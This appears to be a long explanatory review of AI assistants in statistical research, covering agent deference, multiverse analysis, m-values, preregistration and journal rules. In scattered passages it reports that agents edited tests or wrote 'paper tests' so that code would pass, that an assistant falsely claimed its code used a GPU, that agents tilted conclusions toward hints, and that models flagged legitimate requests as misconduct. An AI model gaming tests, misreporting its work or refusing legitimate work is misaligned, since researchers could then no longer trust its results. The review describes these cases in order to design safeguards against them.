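The most detailed evidence concerns misconduct. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tested eight models on 270 research scenarios ranging from naive mistakes to deliberate wrongdoing. When the problem was least explicit, the models recognised 91% of the improper requests if asked to judge them, but refused only about a third if asked to do the work. The models were asked to judge the requests and to do the work in separate conversations, so they may not have noticed the problem while they were helping.

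The models objected more often when the user asked for a judgement. Rewriting an instruction as a question about whether the action was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. A standing instruction to assess each request before answering raised refusals of improper requests from 58% to 87%, and of legitimate ones from 2% to 6%. In a split workflow, "implement this plan" is an instruction, so a researcher who also wants an opinion on the plan should ask for it separately.

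Asking for a judgement also produces false alarms. The models labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. If one request in ten were improper, and the models flagged 92% of those and 25% of the rest, only 29% of their flags would be correct. (The legitimate requests came from the same scenarios as the improper ones, so ordinary research requests would probably cause fewer false alarms.)

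Ignoring clustering is a mistake rather than misconduct. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) comes closer to that case, because it tested how models review excerpts from methods sections. The models almost never gave false reassurance, even when the user claimed confidence or authority. Their main fault was recommending changes to sound methods. How often they did so depended heavily on which company made the model and on whether the user reached it through a consumer product or an API, so the same excerpt could get different verdicts.

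A fair test of whether an assistant catches flawed plans must also include sound ones, because an assistant that objects to everything would catch every flawed plan. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes such a test in engineering, pairing each flawed problem with a valid counterpart.

### How good the advice is

Objecting to a bad method is only useful if the assistant knows a better one. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code to predict outcomes in child welfare, employment and healthcare. In all three tasks, the trap was that past decisions had affected the outcomes in the data.

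In the child-welfare task, hotline workers need to know how likely a child is to be harmed if nobody investigates. The records only show whether someone reported the child again, and investigated families may have received help that made a new report less likely. Suppose that, for a certain kind of family, the chance of another report is 60% without an investigation and 20% with one. If the agency investigated three-quarters of these families, the records will show a rate of 30%, and a model trained on all the records will estimate half the families' actual risk without an investigation.

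The hotline needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation for a family with characteristics *X*. A model trained on all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*] instead. One remedy is to train only on families that nobody investigated. This works if, among families with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to investigate was unrelated to their underlying risk.

Zhang and Coston varied how much the request explained. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity, for child welfare, employment and healthcare, in that order.

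| What the request contained | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the data | 0%, 20%, 0% | 23%, 78%, 2% |
| Also a plain description of how the decision affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | 51%, 51%, 57% | 100%, 99%, 99% |
| The exact target, the assumption and the procedure | 99%, 99%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Without an explanation, even the newer models usually got two of the three tasks wrong, partly because the request never stated the target. A model that predicted the recorded outcome had followed the request literally. The employment data are also famous among economists, so the models may have seen discussions of them in training.

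The middle row is more encouraging because the newer models did as well with a few sentences about the purpose as with a full technical specification. A researcher who is unsure which method to use may therefore do better to explain what the result is for than to specify a technique. However, the study covers only one kind of flaw, which has a well-known remedy.

The models' explanations didn't reliably show what their code did. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses described the problem but left it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the code didn't estimate what the risk would be without an investigation, but the warning helps only if the researcher reads it.

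The models also volunteered less when the request prescribed the procedure. The newer models mentioned the problem in 68% to 84% of those responses, compared with 97% to 100% when they had the plain description and chose the procedure themselves. Only 21% of the correct responses named an assumption that the prescribed procedure depends on. Some of these omissions are natural, because the request had already given the reason for the procedure. But the results support the worry that an assistant with exact instructions will raise fewer concerns. Zhang and Coston prescribed only a correct procedure, so the study doesn't show what the models would have done with a wrong one.

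AI advice about results can also be wrong, or at least it used to be. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, told models that patients in one group had lived for 8.2 months on average and patients in another for 7.5, and asked which group had lived longer. The answer doesn't depend on the p-value, yet several models answered differently when the p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.051. Reminding them of the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values didn't help.

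Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their performance is weak evidence about current ones. The likely cause is still relevant, because researchers make the same mistake and models learn from what researchers write. An AI reviewer may be weakest on errors that are common in published work, which a researcher is also most likely to have picked up. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) reports that competence also varies between models, particularly in causal inference.

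### When advice becomes the decision

A researcher who asks for advice may no longer be the one choosing the method. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Fifty people with experience in causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

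The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent made an honest case for. The participants didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. When they had already taken a side and the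 agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, since both options were defensible and many participants probably had no firm view to give up. The agent was instructed to take a side, which an ordinary assistant isn't. But in a separate check, an agent without those instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A researcher who asks an ordinary agent for advice will probably end up using its defaults.

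The same research also gives the best reason to accept AI help. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. All 50 people in the randomised trial used the agent, so the randomisation doesn't make the comparison with unaided work reliable, and the figures don't separate bad methods from bad code. If the gap is even roughly right, though, many analysts' own mistakes are a bigger risk to their work than an assistant's preferences.

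### Keeping the choice human

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) oppose using language models for most data analysis. They argue that a model's answers depend on its training data and the exact wording of the prompt, so researchers can keep rewording the prompt until the answer fits their hypothesis. In their view, language models, unlike the neutral statistical tests misused in p-hacking, are biased from the start, so even correct use can't guarantee a valid result. They allow exceptions where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but would then have researchers register their prompts in advance.

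The argument is strongest when the model reads the data and gives the answer. It is weaker when the model writes a script, because anyone can inspect the script and rerun it to get the same numbers. Leaving the model out also doesn't prevent the researcher's own errors. In the clustering example, a researcher working alone would have run the same wrong test and taken longer to do it.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues that coding agents are valuable to people who know which analysis they want and how to check it, but may give everyone else a flawed result faster. As an example, Kucharski simulated 100 people whose characteristics and behaviour were pure noise, then asked Claude Code for interesting patterns. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (*p* = 0.019). When Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons,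 the agent corrected for about 25 tests, got a p-value of 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

In a fresh session, the agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (*p* = 0.0001), although the data were random numbers. The same question might not have exposed the problem here, because correcting for 25 tests would give *p* = 0.0025, which is still significant. An expert who relied on that correction would have accepted the result.

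Anthropic's data on how people use Claude Code offers some support for leaving the choice to experts. People who knew the subject succeeded more often and recovered from misunderstandings more easily, while coding skill mattered less. But many researchers aren't experts in the method their study needs. Those who don't know about clustering won't put it in the plan or know to ask about it.

### Letting the AI choose

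The argument for letting the AI choose is that current models may have more statistical knowledge than many of their users. Wu and colleagues concluded from their eye-disease experiment that agents draft analysis plans reliably, but that experts still need to check the formulas and the rules for whom to include. The newer models in Zhang and Coston's study almost always found the right approach when given the purpose.

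Models that can choose between analyses don't always report the more favorable one either. Sun and colleagues gave three models the results of two valid analyses of a generic medicine that was not equivalent to the original. Sometimes the main analysis failed and the backup passed, so the model could report the one that passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so once in 402 opportunities, and the other two models rarely or never did. However, some of the instructions fixed the main analysis, and the models couldn't run further analyses to look for a better result, whereas a coding agent can.

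A hint in the request can still have a large effect. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial agents judged whether financial data contained a real signal for timing investments. Each agent analysed the same samples with neutral instructions, with an added sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal, and with an added sentence saying that timing was very unlikely to work.

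| Agent | Told that timing was unlikely to work | Neutral | Told that research had found a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The figures are the shares of samples in which the agent concluded there was a signal. Some change in its conclusions is reasonable, since a careful analyst should give weight to real earlier findings. But the sentence cited no study, and the optimistic version also produced more positive conclusions in samples that contained no signal. A researcher who mentions "the literature" when asking for an analysis could unintentionally have the same effect.

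Locking an AI-written plan before anyone computes results would stop the agent from reacting to the data, but the agent could still react to the request. The plan would also still reflect the model's defaults, so research teams that use the same model may agree only because they share those defaults. The researcher is still responsible for the result. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that anyone who hands over data analysis needs to understand which methods the system used.

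### Criticism before the plan is frozen

Researchers can still use much of the AI's knowledge by having it criticise their plan. The researcher drafts a plan, explains its purpose, asks the AI what is wrong with it and freezes the revised version before seeing any results. In the clustering example, this would probably catch the error while it is still easy to fix.

The main risk, shown in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, is that the critic gradually starts making the choice. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own preference first, then asking for the best argument against it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Nobody appears to have tested whether these habits reduce deference. They help less when the researcher doesn't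 understand the arguments, and Furtmann and Gerard's results suggest that some of the criticism will be wrong.

When a calculation can settle a criticism, running it is safer than trusting the assistant or the researcher's own training. If the assistant warns about clustering, the researcher can take employment data from a year before any county raised its wage, pick 20 of the 40 counties at random, pretend that they raised it, and run the planned test. Over 1,000 repetitions, a sound test should come out significant about 5% of the time. The test in the example would do so about 38% of the time, which would confirm the warning.

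Such a calculation would not expose the other mistake from the minimum-wage study, which was to control for how many restaurants were open a year after the rise. In the pretend data, no restaurant closed because of a higher wage, so the faulty control would look harmless. A researcher has to understand how wages affect restaurants to recognise that error, and one who doesn't should show the plan to a colleague who does before freezing it.

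## Can the effect of analytic choices be measured after the fact?

A frozen plan commits the researcher to one specification, so nobody finds out what results the other defensible ones would have given. Multiverse analysis runs those as well and reports how the results vary. Researchers can use it on studies that never had a plan, as long as the data are available.

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the decisions in an analysis and the reasonable options for each, then runs the combinations. These multiply quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) gives the example of five decisions with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 analyses. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion analyses.

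*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires every specification to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, and excludes combinations of analytic choices that are invalid or redundant. If a minimum-wage multiverse mixed effects on jobs with effects on hours, part of the spread in its results would come from estimating two different quantities.

Researchers also disagree about the purpose of comparing results across specifications, according to *IPMAN*. Some only want to describe how results vary, while others want a single statistical test across all the specifications. Such a test has to account for the overlap between specifications that reuse the same data.

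Labour used to be the main obstacle to measuring the effect of analytic choices. The original study of the stock-market questions took 343 human researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao put similar questions to their 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. Bertran and colleagues argue that any AI-generated analysis should now include multiverse reporting, which shows the results under many reasonable analytic choices.

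### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows where a reported result falls among the alternatives. Their m-value (short for "multiverse value") is the probability that another sound analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference collection, then:

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)}

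Suppose the minimum-wage researcher reports that employment fell by 4%, and agents produce 200 other analyses of the same data. In 6 of them, employment fell by 4% or more. That is 3% of the analyses, and doubling it gives *m* = 0.06. The doubling allows for equally extreme results in the other direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value. Even if the 200 analyses were independent, the standard error of *m* would be about 0.024, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11.

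| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The data, as if someone repeated the study | The analysis, as if someone else had chosen it |
| What a small value means | The result would be unusual if there were no effect | The result is unusual among the analyses in the collection |
| What it leaves open | Whether the researcher picked the analysis for its result | Whether the effect is real |

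Miao and colleagues build the collection with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. It varies the analysis to see how much an estimate changes, much as an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data. For the immigration question, they pooled the specifications from their persona experiment with those from 20 runs of a neutral agent, which gave about 6,000 specifications. Of these, 4,392 passed an AI review. The collection cost about $100, and researchers can use it to judge any claim on the same question and data.

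The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the width of a typical 95% confidence interval from a single analysis (0.014). The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty on this question than the sampling of respondents did. As with the human teams, some of that spread comes from mixing different measures of immigration and welfare support.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses.

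They consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is possible, but the teams reported an average of 21 analyses each, which does not fit with hiding all but the best result. There are at least two other explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used, so some may look extreme only because the agents' range was too narrow. The agents' analyses had also been reviewed and repaired, while the paper describes no such step for the human ones. A team that ignored clustering would report too large a *Z* and could end up in the tail without any selective reporting.

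### Ten published studies, reanalysed

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150-agent pilot that running more agents mostly rediscovers the same choices. For published papers, they therefore had one agent list the options and another vet them. Each paper's list had between 138 and 266 options. To count as valid, an option had to estimate the quantity the paper was about, suit the research design and not duplicate another option. The vetting agent applied the same standard to the choices made in the original papers. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

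The system then combined the valid options for the four to eight most important decisions in each paper, which produced 1,755 estimates in all. The median cost was $56 a paper. A conclusion "survived" a specification if the estimate had the published direction and *p* < 0.05 on the significance test that the vetting agent had chosen in advance.

The ten papers came from one management journal, and Gao and Xiao kept them anonymous. Two figures in a cell are for two outcomes (D) or for a main and a secondary analysis (F).

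| Paper | Kept the published direction | Survived | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome; the effect was about half the published size |
| B | 72% | 9% | Clustering; a second research design in the paper held up better |
| C | 95% | 3% | Clustering |
| D | 99%, 40% | 78%, 7% | Which of the two outcomes |
| E | 22% | 0% | Using already-treated groups as a comparison |
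| F | 100%, 68% | 67%, 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning, and a test suited to few clusters |
| H | 77% | 0% | A significance test based on the study's random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | Adjusting for an existing trend |
| J | 93% | 47% | A check for effects before the treatment began |

The direction of the effects held up much better than their significance. Paper C contained a real instance of the clustering mistake in the minimum-wage example. It calculated standard errors at a finer level than the level of treatment assignment, and correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150.

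Paper J shows that the survival rate can mislead when most specifications share a bias, because the bias makes a conclusion look robust. The paper's conclusion survived 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about robustness that was wrong when checked against their own data. One stated that clustering at the level of assignment didn't change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents clustered that way.

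A low survival rate doesn't refute a paper, however. A study with little data can lose significance under almost any change, and a specification with a noisier outcome measure may miss a real effect. The ten papers also weren't a random sample, so the table can't show how fragile published research is in general.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied a similar method to 324 finance and accounting papers, with 62,409 specifications. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, 68% of specifications on average kept that direction, and 25% also had *p* < 0.10. For 16% of the claims, the result depended on a single choice, with the claim holding in at least half the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

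Some of that fragility probably comes from the reconstruction. The agents had the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Claims they could reproduce held in 41% of specifications, compared with 14% for the rest.

The results were more reassuring in medicine. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested 579 findings from studies based on a US cancer registry and flagged 55 (9.5%) as potentially sensitive to an analytic choice. Experts reviewed ten of the flags and judged that nine didn't show that a defensible alternative would change the finding in an important way, while the tenth needed more review. Many of these findings were counts and survival rates, which probably leave less room for choice than estimates of cause and effect. Liu and colleagues changed one choice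 at a time, so they would have missed problems that appear only when several choices change together.

### Which analyses get into the collection

All these measures depend on which analyses the agents think of. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. Balaji and colleagues argue that such lists miss real choices and so understate the uncertainty. When researchers tried to sort the decisions in 207 AI analyses of the red-card data into a fixed list, a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit. Around 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the write-up, so a list compiled from write-ups would miss those too.

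The verdict on a paper can depend on which model vets it, partly because one model may miss an analytic choice that another includes. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the same overall verdict as the first model on six papers. On Paper I, it never proposed adjusting for the existing trend, and the survival rate was 46% instead of 10%. On Papers A, D and H, the two models differed on which significance test was appropriate. Paper D's first outcome survived 78% of specifications with one model's test, while the other model rated the study too small for any p-value to be informative. Reasonable statisticians might disagree about that as well.

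AI agents can also tend to make the same analytic choices. All 150 agents in the pilot fitted a trend line, which many human teams had not done, so adding another 150 would probably not have widened the range. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with Codex and found that it agreed with the original on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. High agreement was likely because most analyses were nowhere near the threshold. If each collection had put 13.5% of the analyses below 0.05, only about three-quarters of those in one would also have been below it in the other. Both collections also used the same personas and instructions.

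The instructions matter because they determine how often each kind of analysis appears. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make strongly negative results look ordinary, although neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. (Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the personas and prompts, and say that researchers should fix and report them.)

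More fundamentally, an unusual analysis may be the right one. Suppose 195 of the 200 minimum-wage analyses include the faulty restaurant control, and the five that leave it out find larger job losses. A researcher who correctly reports one of those five gets an m-value of at most 0.05, while one who makes the common mistake gets a value too large to raise concern. Review is supposed to remove faulty analyses, but a reviewer that considers the control sensible will keep them all. A small m-value is a reason to find out which choice made the result unusual and judge that choice on its merits.

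### Correcting the p-value instead

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different measurement for cases where an agent chose the analysis. They rerun the agent with the same prompt on random subsets of the data. Before each rerun, they apply the original analysis to the subset and check whether the p-value is at least as small as the reported one. If the agent chooses the original analysis more often on subsets where it is, the agent's choice depended on the results.

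The correction multiplies the reported p-value by the rate at which the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable, divided by the rate at which the agent picks it overall. For example, if an agent picks the teenage sample in 60% of cases where that sample looks favourable but in 30% of all cases, the ratio is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate down to near the intended 5%.

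This method doesn't need a list of alternatives, since it only records whether the agent made the same choice again. But it needs many reruns, and it works poorly if the request is so open that the agent rarely picks the same analysis twice. It also can't correct for a researcher who reworded the request after seeing the results.

### What a plan catches and a multiverse misses

A multiverse analysis is most useful when the planned method was wrong or was one arbitrary choice among several. In the clustering example, a multiverse analysis that included a suitable test would show that the result was not significant under that test, and the researcher would have to explain why the original test was better.

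A multiverse analysis is much weaker against luck in the data. Suppose a researcher tests twenty unrelated outcomes, finds one significant result by chance and reports only that one. That result could look very robust in a multiverse analysis, because every specification uses the same lucky sample. A plan that named the outcome in advance would have prevented the problem. A multiverse analysis can't recover the other nineteen outcomes if nobody recorded them.

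Readers also can't tell from an m-value whether someone searched for a result. If honest researchers each froze a plan drawn at random from the collection, one in twenty would get an m-value below 0.05. Their p-values would remain valid as long as their methods were sound.

Running the multiverse analysis after the results are known gives researchers another way to p-hack. A researcher who dislikes the answer can drop an inconvenient option as "indefensible", or add ten minor variations of a favourable one to raise the survival rate. The list of specifications therefore needs the same protection as any other method choice. CONFIRM's stability check used a fixed set of alternatives for this reason. A researcher can do the same by listing the alternatives in the frozen plan and naming one as the main specification, so that the others can't replace it.

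## How would a study be run this way, step by step?

In this invented example, the minimum-wage researcher has better data. Every October, a survey covers about 200 people aged 16 to 19 in each of 100 counties. Fifty of those counties raised their minimum wage on 1 January 2025. The researcher expects to find job losses. They have the surveys up to 2024 and will get the October 2025 survey when the statistics office releases it on 2 March 2026. They do all the planning before then, so they can't fit the plan to the results, even by accident.

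Nobody appears to have tested the whole workflow, and the support for its steps is uneven:

| Step | Error it targets | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question and estimand before opening an assistant | The assistant steers the question | Experiments, indirectly: analysts mostly followed an agent's arbitrary advice |
| Draft the plan | Choosing an analysis for its result | Practice in human research, where vague plans did little |
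| Ask for criticism in a separate session | The researcher's own mistakes | Experiments, partly: newer models nearly always avoided one known flaw when told the purpose |
| Settle the data-cleaning rules | Unreported choices in the code | Experiments: a supplied plan mostly corrected an agent's sample |
| Settle the decision rule and have a program apply it | A verdict that suits the user | Experiments, indirectly: an agent under pressure mostly stopped quoting its own rules |
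| Hide the hoped-for result from the assistant that writes the code | Sycophancy | Conflicting experiments on hints, none with a fixed plan |
| Test the code on simulated or shuffled data | Coding errors and invalid tests | Practice in software and statistics |
| Check the code against the plan | Code that departs from the plan | Experiments show the need: one agent added an excluded variable in every completed run |
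| Freeze and timestamp the plan and code | Changes made after seeing results | Practice in human research, and one experiment with AI labelling |
| Log every run | Reporting the best of several runs | Mostly reasoning |
| Record deviations | Hidden changes | Practice in human research |
| Label later exploration | Presenting a lucky find as a test | Practice in human research |

The assistant writes the code before the freeze, using the older surveys. The researcher can then fix any mistakes while no result depends on the code, and freeze the code together with the plan.

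### Planning before the survey comes out

The researcher first writes down the question without using an assistant: did the wage rise reduce the share of people aged 16 to 19 with paid work? The estimand is the average difference, across the 50 counties that raised the wage, between that share in October 2025 and what it would have been without the rise.

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) separates framing a problem from coding it and leaves methodological choices to people. It also encourages researchers to use AI to learn a field's conventions before coding. A researcher can follow both pieces of advice by writing the question first and then asking the AI for background. Bridgeford and colleagues based the rules on their own experience rather than on experiments. The rules are for software that people will use more than once,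 so a script for a single study is a borderline case.

The first draft of the plan compares teenagers in the two groups of counties in 2025 and treats each teenager as independent. In a new session, the researcher explains the purpose, leaves out the expected answer and asks what is wrong with the plan. Suppose the assistant makes nine criticisms. Two are right: the groups may have differed before the rise, and teenagers in the same county aren't independent. The researcher rejects another, a suggestion to use the faulty restaurant control. All nine go into a file with the researcher's reply to each.

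The revised plan calculates one number per county, the change in the employment share from October 2024 to October 2025, and then:

estimate = average change in counties that raised the wage − average change in the other counties

This recovers the estimand if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rise. The changes between 2023 and 2024 had a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points across counties. If that holds for 2025, the standard error will be 5.0 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1.0 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval will extend about 2 points on either side of the estimate.

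The cleaning rules say that age means age on the day of the interview, that paid work means at least one paid hour in the survey week, and that people who gave no answer drop out. Every county counts equally. The decision rule has these outcomes:

| Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | Job losses supported |
| Entirely above −3 points | Large job losses ruled out |
| Meets both conditions | Small job losses supported |
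| Meets neither | Unresolved |

About 30% of these teenagers work, so a 3-percentage-point fall would be a tenth of their jobs. If the true fall is that large, the study has about an 84% chance of supporting the conclusion that jobs were lost. If there is no effect, it has about the same chance of ruling out large losses.

### Writing the code without knowing the hypothesis

A different AI session writes the code. The researcher gives it the plan without the introduction or the decision rule, because a rule such as "supported if the interval is below zero" would reveal the hypothesis. The researcher writes the few lines of code that apply the rule. In the files, the counties are labeled group 0 and group 1, and no file name mentions wages.

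Published advice offers only loose support for hiding the hypothesis from the assistant. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the ten rules, recommends giving a model everything it needs and as little else as possible. His reason is that models lose track of details in long inputs, which has nothing to do with bias. A complete plan leaves the assistant few choices that a hint of the hypothesis could influence, so hiding it probably has little benefit. An assistant that hasn't been told what a column means is also less likely to notice something odd in it, though the earlier critic, which was told the study's purpose, partly makes up for that.

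*AI usage* (Heiss, 2026) describes a stricter habit. Heiss, a public policy scholar, uses Claude Code only in separate projects with simulated data, has it write documents explaining what it did, and generally rewrites the code completely. Heiss does this to add friction and avoid over-reliance. The agent also can't search through real results, because it never has them.

The researcher writes the tests before asking for any code, as Bridgeford and colleagues recommend. One test is a made-up file of ten people from one county. A 15-year-old and a 20-year-old are outside the age range, and two others gave no answer. Of the remaining six, three have jobs, so the code must return 50%. The survey records "no answer" as 9, so a program that counted any number above zero as a job would return 62.5%.

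The next two tests use the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from before any county raised its wage. The first assigns a pretend wage rise to 50 randomly chosen counties, as in the clustering example, and repeats this 1,000 times. Between about 36 and 64 of the 1,000 estimates should be significant. For the second test, a script removes one in ten jobs from the 2024 data for the chosen counties and repeats the exercise. The average estimate should then be close to −3 points. If it is +3, the code has subtracted the groups in the wrong order.

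The tests have to be kept where the assistant can't edit them. Bridgeford and colleagues warn of "paper tests", which pass because the agent has inserted invented inputs or dummy functions, and of agents that change a test to make it pass. An assistant's report of success can't replace testing. Poldrack asked Claude Code for a version of a brain-imaging tool that would run faster on a Mac's graphics chip. Claude said the new version used the chip, but a quick test showed that it didn't and that it was much slower than the original. Several hours of debugging revealed that the algorithm could not work on that chip.

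Meanwhile, a colleague writes a second program from the same plan. On the older surveys, the two programs give different results for roughly 4,000 people near the age limits. The assistant had calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the year of the survey, although the plan specified age on the day of the interview. The researcher has the assistant correct this, compares the code with the plan line by line, and adds a check that stops the program unless it finds exactly 100 counties.

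On 20 February the researcher preregisters the plan, code and tests on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository. The Center for Open Science's *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template* gives advice on which OSF form to use. The registered copy is read-only, and the researcher makes the local copies read-only too, because an agent with permission to edit a frozen file could do so by accident.

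### Running the analysis

When the survey comes out, the researcher can run the frozen code with one command, without an assistant. If the code fails, the assistant can see the error message and a simulated file that reproduces it, but no estimates.

A script logs the time of each run, a fingerprint of the code and what happened. The first run stops because a software package is missing. The second stops because the program finds 99 counties, one fewer than the plan expected. Two counties that had not raised the wage had merged in mid-2025.

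The researcher handles this deviation well by registering an amendment that gives the date and the reason and notes that nobody has seen a result yet. The researcher then combines the two counties' records in the 2024 survey too. Agha (2026), in *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing*, uses a similar system in a real study of software that detects AI-written text, registering each departure from the locked plan as an amendment with its own date, rationale and identifier.

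The third run gives an estimate of −1.6 points, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to 0.4, and the program prints "unresolved". Leaving out the merged county altogether gives −1.5, and the program again prints "unresolved", so the paper reports both results.

Suppose the researcher handles the next problem badly. Disappointed by the verdict, they notice that 12 counties have large universities, where student employment rises and falls with term dates. Dropping those counties changes the estimate to −2.3, with an interval from −4.4 to −0.2, and the verdict to "supported". In the paper, the researcher reports only that the study excluded university counties. The reason is respectable and might have been a good one in February, but the researcher went looking for it because of the result. Readers never learn that the verdict from the planned analysis was unresolved.

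In a late-stage drug trial, this change would mean the result could not count as confirmation. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), which covers trials that use AI models to process or analyse data, treats results as post hoc if anyone makes an unplanned change to the data processing or the models after the dataset has been opened. A peer reviewer could also catch the change by comparing the paper with its plan, and Scienceverse demonstrates software that retrieves preregistrations to make the comparison easier.

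The researcher can still report the university analysis next to the planned result, under a heading that calls it exploratory. Anything an agent finds if it now explores the data can be reported the same way. Suppose the agent tries 60 analyses and finds that restaurant workers lost hours (*p* = 0.004). A correction for 60 tests would require *p* ≤ 0.0008, so the finding fails even that check. The researcher could make it the main hypothesis of a new plan for the October 2026 survey.

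### What journals, registries and regulators ask for

Journals mostly ask authors to disclose AI use after the work is done. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a count by a company that serves authors, found that 44 of 49 policies required this disclosure, most often in the methods section. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires authors to declare AI-written code in detail in the methods section, and holds that code to the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other code.

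The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to JournalMetrics, a site that explains journal rules, authors who use AI for data analysis now have to say so in the methods section. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine surgical journal, calls for more detail: the full prompt, the tool and its version, and the date and time of the query. That works for a single question to a chatbot, but an agent session can run to hundreds of messages, so the practical equivalent is to attach the log.

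Economics journals put more weight on checking the code. The American Economic Review asks authors to describe any AI use in preparing the manuscript, and under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, a data editor checks whether the results can be reproduced. The analysis that excludes the university counties would pass this check, because its code does produce −2.3.

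None of these rules requires authors to show who chose the method, or when. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, from a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark, comes closest. It allows AI to help write analysis code but requires the methodological framework to primarily reflect the author's own scientific perspective. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard list of what to report in behavioural research that uses language models.

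No major registry appears to require researchers to state how they plan to use AI in the analysis, and they seldom do so voluntarily. *Reporting AI-Assisted Methods in PROSPERO-Registered Oncology SLR Protocols* examined 52,867 plans for reviews of cancer research and found that 374 (0.7%) mentioned AI. Many of the other reviews may not have used AI.

Drug regulators come closest to requiring the split workflow, though their documents address AI models more than coding assistants. EMA expects companies running late-stage trials to freeze the data-processing steps and all models, and to document them in the analysis plan, before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. For high-impact uses, it may also ask for a model's full architecture and training data, which a company using a commercial chatbot could hardly supply. This is a practical reason to have the assistant write an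 ordinary script in advance, since the regulator can read the script and no AI model takes part in the analysis.

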